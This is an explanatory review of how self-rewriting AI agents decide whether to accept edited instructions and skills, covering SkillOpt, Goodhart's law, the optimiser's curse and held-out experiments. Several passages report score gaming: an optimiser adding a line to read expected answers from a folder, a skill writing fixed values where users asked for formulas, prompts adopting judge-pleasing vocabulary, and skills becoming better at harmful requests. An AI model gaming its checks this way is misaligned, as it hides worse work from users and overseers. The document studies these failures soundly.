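# Acceptance criteria for agent instructions and skills that agents rewrite themselves

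## How agents rewrite their own instructions and how a change is accepted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The harness is everything else that shapes the model's work: its instructions, its tools, its memory and the control code that runs the steps in a loop. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the word scaffold in their survey of agents that improve themselves, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

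Much of a harness is plain text. Instructions are text that the model receives with every task. A skill is a saved procedure that the agent loads when a task needs it. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an open format in which a skill has a name, a description, a body of written steps and, optionally, reference files and scripts. In experiments, researchers often paste the skill into the prompt for every task, which makes it hard to distinguish from instructions.

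Until recently, people wrote agents' instructions and skills by hand. Now a model often writes them, using records of the agent's successes and failures. An acceptance rule, which many papers call a gate, then determines whether the proposed text (the candidate) replaces the version in use (the incumbent). According to *EvoSkill v2* (2026), most skill optimisers keep a candidate only if it passes some check on its scores. In the simplest version, the agent attempts the same fixed set of tasks with each text, and the candidate is accepted if its average score is higher.

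### Why teams edit text instead of retraining the model

The alternative to rewriting instructions is to change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Outsiders often cannot do this with the strongest commercial models, and doing it with open models is expensive. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *GEPA* that reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights by trial and reward, typically takes tens of thousands of runs to fit a new task. Their method, which rewrites prompts instead, beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

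Text also has the advantage that a person can read a skill file and undo a bad change by restoring the old version. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which they see as more stable.

### One loop, step by step

SkillOpt is a useful example because its rule for accepting edits is strict and the system is well documented. The system, described in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, uses two models. A target model does the tasks, and its weights never change. An optimiser model studies the results and edits the skill. The same model can fill both roles, in which case the agent is in effect editing itself. When small models filled both roles, they achieved 56 to 74% of the gain achieved with a much stronger optimiser.

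Yang and colleagues divide each benchmark's tasks into training, selection and test splits, with a default ratio of 2:1:7. The loop then makes four passes over the training tasks, each divided into steps.

1. The target model attempts a batch of tasks from the training split, normally 40, with the incumbent skill. The harness records messages, tool calls and answers, and a grader gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1.
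2. The optimiser model goes through these records in groups of eight, failures separately from successes, and proposes edits that add, delete or replace a passage.
3. It merges duplicates, resolves contradictions in favour of fixing failures, ranks the rest and keeps only a few: at most four early on, falling to two. The limit exists because an unrestricted rewrite can erase rules that already work.
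4. The surviving edits turn the incumbent into a candidate. The target model attempts the selection split with it, and the average result is the candidate's validation score.
5. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if its validation score is strictly higher. A tie means rejection.
6. If the candidate fails, its edits go into a buffer together with the score drop they caused. The optimiser model receives this buffer as negative feedback for the rest of the pass.

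Written out, with n selection tasks and rᵢ(s) for the score on task i under skill s, the loop accepts a candidate s′ over an incumbent s when

(1/n) Σ rᵢ(s′) > (1/n) Σ rᵢ(s).

When the grader only passes or fails each attempt, this means the candidate must solve at least one more task than the incumbent did.

From the second pass on, the optimiser model also writes general guidance into a protected block of the skill. It bases this guidance on what improved, got worse or stayed the same when the target model repeats 20 training tasks under the previous pass's skill and the current one. In the paper, this block must pass the same acceptance rule, but the released software inserts it unconditionally by default, according to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*. A skill from a default installation can therefore contain a passage that no test approved on its own.

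The best skill is tested on the test split only after the last pass. The tasks in this split are held-out, meaning they played no part in writing candidates or choosing among them. Yang and colleagues also call the selection split held-out, but the loop uses that split at every step, so a score on it is not independent evidence in the same way.

Microsoft's *SkillOpt* project page shows one run on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. The validation score rose from 68.6% to 81.4%, or from 96 to 114 of the 140 selection tasks. The loop rejected the candidate from the fourth step because it failed on the selection split, even though it had improved on the training tasks. On the test split, the final skill raised the agent's score from 70.9% to 85.8%. In another ALFWorld run, the loop accepted simple rules to match object names exactly, so that the agent does not substitute a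 cup for a mug, and to look first in places it has not yet searched.

### What SkillOpt achieved

Yang and colleagues compared SkillOpt with no skill, human-written skills, skills that a model wrote in one go, and several rival optimisers. They tested seven target models on six benchmarks in direct chat, and one of those models, GPT-5.5, on five benchmarks in each of two coding harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 comparisons. For GPT-5.5 in direct chat, the average score rose from 58.8 to 82.3, which is 5.4 points higher than the average from picking the best rival separately for each benchmark.

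The skills behind these numbers are short, roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each came from one to four accepted updates, and an update can include several changes to the text. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, a single accepted update came with a rise from 33.1 to 72.1. Training used between 21 and 214 million tokens per skill, but a team does it only once. The skills also kept some of their value on other models, other harnesses and a related benchmark.

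### The case for the validation score

The argument for the rule is that nobody can tell a good edit from a bad one by reading it. According to Microsoft's *SkillOpt* announcement, a revision that looks reasonable can degrade performance unnoticed. Without a test, such revisions would accumulate.

There is strong evidence that skills can lower an agent's performance. In the SkillOpt experiments, a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote from a task description lowered GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA from 50.0 to 20.4, and a skill written by a human expert lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on ALFWorld from 73.1 to 56.7. Huang and colleagues had five models write skills from the experience of six target models in five domains, and the skill lowered performance in 25% of the pairings.

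Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to read two skills for the same agent and pick the one that worked better. Over 151 pairs, it chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the skills differed in performance by five points or more, it usually picked the worse one and was right only 15.8% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% when it had a checklist of features associated with useful skills. But they derived the checklist from pairs with large performance differences in the same experiment, so the improvement may be smaller on new pairs.

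The evidence that the acceptance rule itself produces SkillOpt's gains is less direct. Yang and colleagues ran versions without the edit limit, without the buffer of rejected edits and without the end-of-pass guidance, and scores mostly fell, but every version kept the acceptance rule. Their evidence for the rule is that validation scores tracked test scores during training and that most proposals were rejected. Still, given how often plausible text does harm, some test on real tasks looks far better than none.

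### Where the loop comes from

SkillOpt is one of several systems that use a score to guide the rewriting of text or code. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed a model its earlier prompts with their training scores and asked for better ones. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved prompts together with the prompts that mutate them. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a compiler that generates prompts for programs with several model calls. GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues) added written reflection on what went wrong and drew new candidates from prompts that did best on at least one task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own code and used benchmark tests instead of the mathematical proof of improvement that an older theoretical design required.

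GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep many versions. SkillOpt builds only on its current version, so a mistaken acceptance becomes the starting point for all later rewrites. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) compares SkillOpt with two methods that have different acceptance rules. One has no score test, so every rewrite takes effect. The other requires the score to rise by more than a set margin and uses partial credit to decide close cases.

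According to its skills.sh listing, *SkillOpt-Sleep* applies the same kind of rule to everyday work. It lets a user's coding agent review its past sessions at night, redo recurring tasks and rewrite its own instructions and skills. By default, it keeps only changes that raise a score on tasks set aside for testing them. The live files change only when the user adopts the result or has turned on automatic adoption.

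### Three ways the rule can fail

A higher validation score measures performance on one set of tasks on one occasion, and the gain may not be real because language models do not give the same answer every time. Accepting a candidate that wins by luck but brings no real improvement on new tasks is a false promotion. *SAGE* (2026) points out that SkillOpt's rule relies on the bare value of the score, with no guard against sampling noise. SkillOpt's mathematics benchmark had 35 training tasks, which at the default ratio implies about 18 for selection, so one lucky answer adds more than five points. In the runs that *EvoSkill v2* examined in detail, every SkillOpt rejection was decided by two tasks or fewer, while the outcomes of more tasks than that varied from one attempt to the next. The same noise could also get a candidate accepted. *SkillAdam* (2026), which presents a rival method, includes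 one run on one benchmark in which SkillOpt's accepted step-by-step updates hovered around or below the starting test accuracy. Noise does not explain away a gain of 39 points on OfficeQA, so false promotion is more of a danger with the small improvements that come later.

The gain may instead be real but come with regressions, which are tasks that the incumbent solves and the candidate fails. SkillOpt would accept a candidate that solves ten tasks the incumbent failed and fails nine the incumbent solved, because the net gain is one. If all nine are of one kind, such as monthly invoices, the agent no longer works for the people who rely on it for invoices. SkillOpt does look for regressions at the end of each pass, and the optimiser model's prompt makes preventing them the first priority. But this only guides the model that writes the edits, and the acceptance rule still compares two averages,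 which don't show regressions.

Finally, the score can rise while something that nobody measured gets worse. Any score is a proxy for what users, the organisation that runs the agent, and third parties value. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption of their system that better results on coding benchmarks indicate better coding ability. SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill shows how such an assumption can fail. The benchmark's grader reads the values in cells, and a formula that a script has just written may have no stored value until a spreadsheet program recalculates it. The loop therefore produced a rule to write computed values instead of formulas, even when the request mentions formulas. This rule was among the accepted edits in a run that raised the test score from 40.4 to 78.9. But a user who wanted a working formula gets figures that will not update when the data change.

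That is a side effect, a change in behaviour that a rewrite causes but the validation score does not measure. Other side effects could be much worse than a dead spreadsheet cell. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt's routine with a judge that rewarded completing the task, whether the task was harmful or benign. Under that score, an edit that makes the agent better at carrying out a malicious request can become a permanent part of its skill. Yang and colleagues recommend the loop mainly for tasks with automatic checks or other reliable feedback. They accept that the gate may need stronger evaluation by people or models where success is subjective or has several dimensions.

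## Theory: why the change with the best score may not be the best change

Economists, statisticians and decision analysts had worked out much of what can go wrong when choosing the change with the best score before any agent edited its own skills. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For an agent, the measure is the validation score, and the goal is what the agent's stakeholders (the people its work affects) value.

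### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a metric can fail to serve the goal behind it. It describes a decision-maker who cares about a goal G, can act only on a metric M, and accepts anything that scores above a threshold. An acceptance rule fits this description, with the current version's score as the threshold.

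In regressional Goodhart, the metric M is the goal G plus random noise. When M is high, G is probably high too, but the noise is probably also favourable, so G is predictably lower than M. Suppose a loop writes five versions of a customer-service skill, all about equally good. The version with the highest score will usually be one that happened to suit the validation tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

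Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a score might give extra credit for finishing a task in fewer steps. Ordinary runs are often short because the agent understood the task, so the credit goes to good work. But successive edits could cut steps until the agent no longer checks its results, and then fewer steps mean worse work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply.

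Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimizer acts on something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. An edit that tells the agent to explain itself at length can therefore raise the grader's score without making the answers more useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case from a production system. A rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge model scored higher, and the pass rate for the agent's rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

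Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a different aim. Manheim and Garrabrant use the (possibly invented) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In instruction editing, the second party could be an optimiser model whose objective is to get its edits accepted. If it finds the expected answers in a readable folder, it could add a line telling the agent to look there first. An acceptance rule based only on the score would keep that line however it came about, so this can happen without any intent to cheat. In practice, the four forms of Goodhart often occur together and can be hard to tell apart.

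The damage from selection depends heavily on rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (formally, if the discrepancy's distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and further selection does harm. The sampling error in an average over pass/fail tasks is close to a bell curve. The value that the score leaves out may not be, because an agent that deletes a customer's database does far more harm than one that fails a single task.

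### When the score omits something people value

Goodhart's law is a warning that a measure may fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions an incomplete measure must eventually fail. In the paper's model, a person values L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The robot changes the world step by step to raise its objective. Because resources are limited, past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

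The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise the robot's objective, so the process would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's total utility falls below any level one cares to name. There are two:

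- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

The model also assumes that people always prefer more of every attribute and that the robot optimises its objective as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. They tried every other pair of attributes, and the outcome was eventually negative each time.

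The theorem applies only in part to agents that edit their own skills. An agent has limited time and context, so it has to trade thoroughness against speed, and asking the user before a risky step against finishing the task. But a SkillOpt skill comes from one to four accepted updates, so it is far from fully optimised. A poor skill also leaves room for an early edit to improve everything at once. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about a loop that optimises the same incomplete score for months, but not a reason to refuse a large early gain. It does not predict when the decline would begin.

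Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, which guarantees improvement only if the robot does not waste resources, the objective always covers the attributes that matter most at the time, and the world changes slowly between reviews. Without the assumption about waste, the person's best guarantee is to switch the robot off immediately. For agents, limits on regressions and checks for side effects are attempts at the first remedy, and human review is an attempt at the second.

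### Weights, choices among outputs and persistent text

Much of the research on over-optimisation concerns training, or sampling several outputs and returning the one with the best score. Wahi compares these two methods with rewriting a persistent prompt. All three can exploit the same flaw in a grader. If the grader gives longer answers higher scores, training can make the model wordier, selection can return the wordiest output, and a prompt edit can add an instruction to elaborate. The methods differ in how much they can change behaviour, how long an error lasts and what a reviewer can see.

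Selection can only return something the model already produces, whereas training can make behaviour common that was previously so rare that nobody would have come across it. Measured by KL divergence, choosing the best of n samples shifts the distribution of outputs by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2 for 20 samples.

Restricting edits to a prompt does not set a comparable limit, since a one-line instruction can change behaviour far more than a long addition. SkillOpt's cap of four edits per step makes changes easier to review, but it does not bound their effect, because one edit can replace a large block of text and small edits accumulate over many steps.

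An accepted edit also lasts. A bad answer picked from several samples affects one user, but a bad line in a shared skill affects every later task that uses the skill. The line is still easier to find and undo than a change to the model's weights.

Wahi illustrates the difference in reach with a calculation over five imaginary outputs, whose average true quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the grader overrates two rare, poor outputs. Selecting from more samples first raises true quality to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A restricted family of prompts ends at 0.60, because it cannot concentrate entirely on the poor output with the highest score. In the other version, the grader overrates a poor output that is already common, and the same family of prompts ends at 0.04. Limited reach therefore protects against grader errors on rare outputs but not on common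 ones. The distributions are invented, not taken from experiments on language models, and Wahi does not rank the three methods by safety.

### The optimiser's curse

A score that leaves nothing out is still an estimate from a limited number of attempts, and picking the highest estimate introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if each estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate.

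Take 20 candidate skills that are equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%, and give each candidate 100 tasks. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to solve about 69% of tasks, nine points more than it really does. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates and tasks.

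| Equally good candidates | 18 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 points | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 13.4 points | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 21.6 points | 9.1 points | 4.6 points |

SkillOpt uses roughly 18 selection tasks for its mathematics benchmark, so an apparent gain of ten points on a set of that size could easily be luck.

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent, but in most loops they are not, because all candidates attempt the same tasks. An easy sample raises every score together, and this shared error does not help one candidate beat another. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the nine points become about 6.5, and with 0.75 they become about 4.6. Candidates that differ by only a line or two should have highly correlated errors, though randomness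 in the agent's own runs reduces the correlation. Sharing tasks makes comparisons fairer, but it does not make the absolute scores accurate. An easy sample can still inflate every score by several points, which becomes visible only when someone tests the winner on other tasks.

The example is also a bad case because no candidate is really better than the others. Smith and Winkler show that the expected disappointment falls as the true values get further apart. Their original figures understated the problem, so the ones here come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). With three equal options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time. In the example with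 100 tasks, three standard deviations is nearly 15 points, so luck matters mainly for gains smaller than that.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse by adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods. The simplest version moves each score towards the average expected from experience. Suppose the true success rates of rewrites typically differ by two points and the standard error is 4.9 points. The adjustment then keeps only about 14% of an apparent lead, so a nine-point lead shrinks to 1.3 points. If true rates typically differ by ten points, it keeps about 81%. The method requires some knowledge of how good rewrites usually are, which a team may not have when it sets up a loop.

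This adjustment does not change the ranking if every candidate has taken the same test and there is no other reason to favour one. The candidate with the best score is still the best choice based on that test, but by less than it appears. Replacing the incumbent also carries a risk, because a rewrite may have unmeasured side effects, while people already have experience with the old version. A real gain of one point may not justify that risk, even if an apparent gain of nine points would have.

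### Reusing the same tasks

A loop repeatedly writes new candidates after seeing how earlier ones did, tests them on the same tasks, and chooses among them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of false promotion in such loops.

The optimiser's curse also applies within a single round. When a loop tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it favours candidates whose scores were raised by luck.

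Repeated testing across rounds creates more chances for error. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a useless change, 20 independent tests of useless changes have a 64% chance of approving at least one. Requiring only a higher score is much less strict than such a test. If the incumbent and an equally good candidate get different results on 20 tasks, the candidate scores higher 41% of the time. Statisticians have standard corrections for both of these problems. The simplest divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so 200 comparisons with a total error rate of 5% allow 0.025% for each.

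The remaining source is adaptation, which means that earlier results on the validation tasks shape later candidates. An extreme example shows why correcting for the number of tests is not enough. An agent that can only guess gives an arbitrary answer to each of 100 yes-or-no validation tasks. In every round, the optimiser model adds a line to the skill that flips the answer to a different task, and the rule keeps the line if the score rises. After 100 rounds the agent answers all the validation tasks correctly, but it still has to guess on new ones. This happens even though every accepted line raised the score and the optimiser model received only acceptances and rejections, not scores. A correction for the loop's 100 comparisons is too small because, depending on the feedback, the loop could have ended with any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers.

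SkillOpt is far less exposed than this. Its optimiser model writes edits from the training tasks and cannot tailor them to individual selection tasks. But it receives each rejected edit and the drop in the validation score, so some information about the selection tasks reaches later candidates. Using fresh selection tasks in every round would stop this leak, but the errors from selection and repeated testing would remain.

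Fresh tasks take effort to create, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse old ones safely, usually by limiting how much each answer reveals. In the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues developed in 2015, the analyst sends questions to a gatekeeper that holds the protected data. If the training data and the protected data give nearly the same answer, the gatekeeper returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new. If they disagree, it returns the protected answer with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The noise follows the principles of differential privacy, which limit how much any single data point can influence the result.

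Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, was designed for competition leaderboards. It records the best score so far, and when a new entry beats that score by a clear margin, it publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. With a margin of three points, the yes-or-no trick above would fail, because each flipped answer adds only one point.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analyse an even stricter version that returns a single bit: the entry either beat the best so far or did not. If improvements are rare, few different histories are possible, and the number of histories limits how far the loop can have adapted to the data. With T entries, there are at most C(T − 1, j − 1) ways to arrive at the j-th improvement. With n validation examples, the error in the score at that point is then very likely to be below

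√(ln(2 C(T − 1, j − 1) / δⱼ) / 2n),

where δⱼ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. For 50 entries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the bound grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. Those are useful numbers. But if the same formula is applied to 100 tasks, which is closer to what an agent loop has, the bounds are 17 and 33 points. Sun and colleagues also count possible histories in their acceptance rule, REUSE, but use the count to set a stricter test for each comparison.

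### A limit on what the agent can become

Another approach restricts the candidates instead of the feedback. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from a limited sample. The answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The agent in the example above has room for one line per task, so its capacity is at least 100.

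Wang and colleagues prove that learning with guarantees for every possible distribution of data remains possible if, and only if, the capacity of everything the agent could reach through its own edits has a fixed limit. Checking each version separately is not enough, because a collection of simple versions can have a large capacity as a whole. From this they derive a rule with two parts. It accepts a change only if:

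1. the error rate on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, and
2. the new version belongs to a family with a capacity of at most K, which the designers fixed before looking at the validation data.

Here ε is a bound on the error of any score in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the incumbent's score is ε too low and the candidate's is ε too high. If the training and validation data are independent samples from one fixed distribution, then with high probability every accepted change is a real improvement of at least τ. The loop can reuse the same validation data for any number of rounds, as long as nobody uses them to adjust the family or the thresholds.

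The difficulty is the size of ε, which is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n) for n validation tasks and a failure probability of δ. If we ignore a constant factor, ε is 36 points when the capacity K is 10, δ is 5% and there are 100 tasks. A candidate would then need to beat the incumbent by twice ε, or 72 points. A team would need about 21,000 tasks to reduce the required lead to five points.

For agents that edit only text, the capacity condition is easy to meet. If the model stays the same and skills have a maximum length, only finitely many skills are possible, so capacity has a limit. It has no obvious limit if the agent can keep adding memories, tools and code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical estimates of capacity may be loose, and that their guarantee requires that the agent cannot weaken the rule. A similar problem arises when an agent controls the evidence the rule relies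 on, for instance by writing its own tests. For now, their result gives teams a reason to cap the length of skills and demand a margin, but not a formula for setting either.

### Why short texts may overfit little

All these bounds describe the worst case. Instruction editing is probably usually far from it, because a short text cannot hold much information about the validation tasks. The agent in the earlier example needed 100 lines to memorise 100 arbitrary answers. A one-page skill that raises the score must do so mostly through advice that applies to many tasks.

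Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on agents that do machine learning research. One agent, the explorer, developed a model and could check its score on validation data without limit. Another agent then compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent received only this prompt and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result. If the explorer had raised its score by exploiting quirks of the validation data, the short prompt should not have preserved that gain.

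Across eight datasets, the 32-token prompts were enough to match or beat the explorer's validation result, within a 5% tolerance, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. One strategy for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight. When the explorer received one-bit feedback instead of numerical scores, the final models did as well or slightly better on held-out data for all eight datasets.

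The researchers also checked that the method can detect overfitting. They gave the explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 recorded points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with a 128-token prompt could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

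This is strong evidence about research strategies, but agent skills differ in important ways. The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 examples, except for one measured in millions of tokens of text, while an agent loop may have a few dozen tasks. SkillOpt's skills are also longer, at 300 to 2,000 tokens. The formal guarantee is weak even for short prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples, the bound on the error is about 20 points. With 100 tasks it exceeds 100 points, which makes it meaningless. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although useful prompts come from a much smaller set.

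The history of public benchmarks also supports the optimistic view. Researchers have tuned models against the same image-recognition tests for years. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht and colleagues built new versions of two such tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 2019. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new tests, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards. One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so there are fewer independent chances to get lucky than there are entries. The same should be true of skills that differ by a few lines.

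Evidence on prompts is more mixed. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) studied prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images. Even the longest prompts tested showed little overfitting, and prompts could not fit labels that had been assigned at random. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher on training tasks than on test tasks. They considered this fairly harmless, because prompts overfitted to a similar extent and those with higher training accuracy still tended to do better on validation tasks. Training scores can therefore help a team choose among prompts, but reporting the winning prompt's training score would still overstate what the agent can do.

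*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes overfitting as prevalent when data are scarce, because the score on a small sample may be unreliable. Bertran and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues on tuning the settings of machine learning systems, which found that overfitting to validation data was common. It was usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that tuning selected settings that did worse than the defaults.

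The short-text argument also does not cover cases where the tasks change. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer and collect narrow instructions as optimisation continues. Such a prompt may keep its performance on held-out tasks from the same source but get worse on harder or slightly different ones. Even a rule as short as "the total is always in the last column" would pass any test drawn from the same company's spreadsheets but fail at a company that puts the total elsewhere.

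A team cannot determine from theory alone how large these effects are in practice. The size of the optimiser's curse depends on how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated and how often a rewrite is a real improvement. The harm from an omitted attribute depends on how soon raising the score starts to make something else worse. The formulas assume these quantities are known, and a team can learn them only by running loops and testing the accepted changes on tasks the loops have never used.

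## Experiments on whether accepted changes hold up on new tasks

Since July 2026, several research groups have tested whether instructions, skills and harnesses accepted by a loop also improve results on tasks the loop had never used. Some changes kept almost all of their gains, and others lost them. The results depended heavily on how good the agent was at the start, how many tasks the loop had used to choose its changes, and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones.

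### Fresh tasks of the same kind

The mildest test uses new tasks from the same source as the validation tasks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran this test on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The models sorted questions by type (the TREC dataset), sorted messages from bank customers (Banking77) or solved school maths problems (GSM8K). In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 held-out items.

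With 16 selection items, the final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Loops with inflated scores could still improve held-out accuracy. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, loops with 16 items gained about 14 points on TREC, and loops with 256 items gained 20 to 24. But after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the current one, depending on the model and the task. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already good, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

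GEPA's validation scores also overstated its real gains, especially with few validation items. When it started from its own best program and had 16 validation items, its validation scores rose by 25 points on both datasets, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, its validation scores rose by 3.0 and 3.7 points, while the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

A team can therefore trust the direction of a large gain after replacing an empty skill, but it needs fresh tasks to tell whether changes to an already good skill help. These experiments used short questions with one right answer. The problem is probably worse for agents that work in many steps, because their results vary more from one attempt to the next.

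### Evolved harnesses and equal budgets

A loop also gives the agent many attempts at each task, and extra attempts help even if nobody changes the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated the two effects by giving every method a budget of five attempts per task. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent solves technical problems at a command line, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. There were four ways to spend the budget:

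- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement lets the agent revise its previous attempt.
- Harness evolution rewrites one harness for all tasks, using a method called AHE.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models. In some runs the methods had access to unit tests, which automatically check whether an attempt succeeded.

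| Method | No unit tests | Unit tests, one answer | Unit tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, evolution made the agent slightly worse, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3 to 69.7. With tests, evolution added 2.1 points and parallel sampling added 14.4. The comparison with tests favours parallel sampling because it uses them to pick a correct answer out of five, and a user's new request rarely comes with such tests. A finished harness also needs only one attempt per task, so it could still be worth having if its gains carried over to new tasks.

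Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 with both the starting harness and the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. They take this as a sign that the rewrites contain shortcuts for particular tasks. That may be right, but with only ten validation tasks, each worth ten points, choosing the best version is largely luck. With 34 test tasks and two runs, the experiment could also have missed a real gain of three or four points.

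Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat better results in *Beneath the Surface*. They evolved 16 agents, one for each combination of four methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of banking tasks), and ran each final agent eight times on every task. On tasks reserved for testing, average success rose for 10 of the 16 agents. If each result were a coin toss, ten or more agents would improve 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general benefit.

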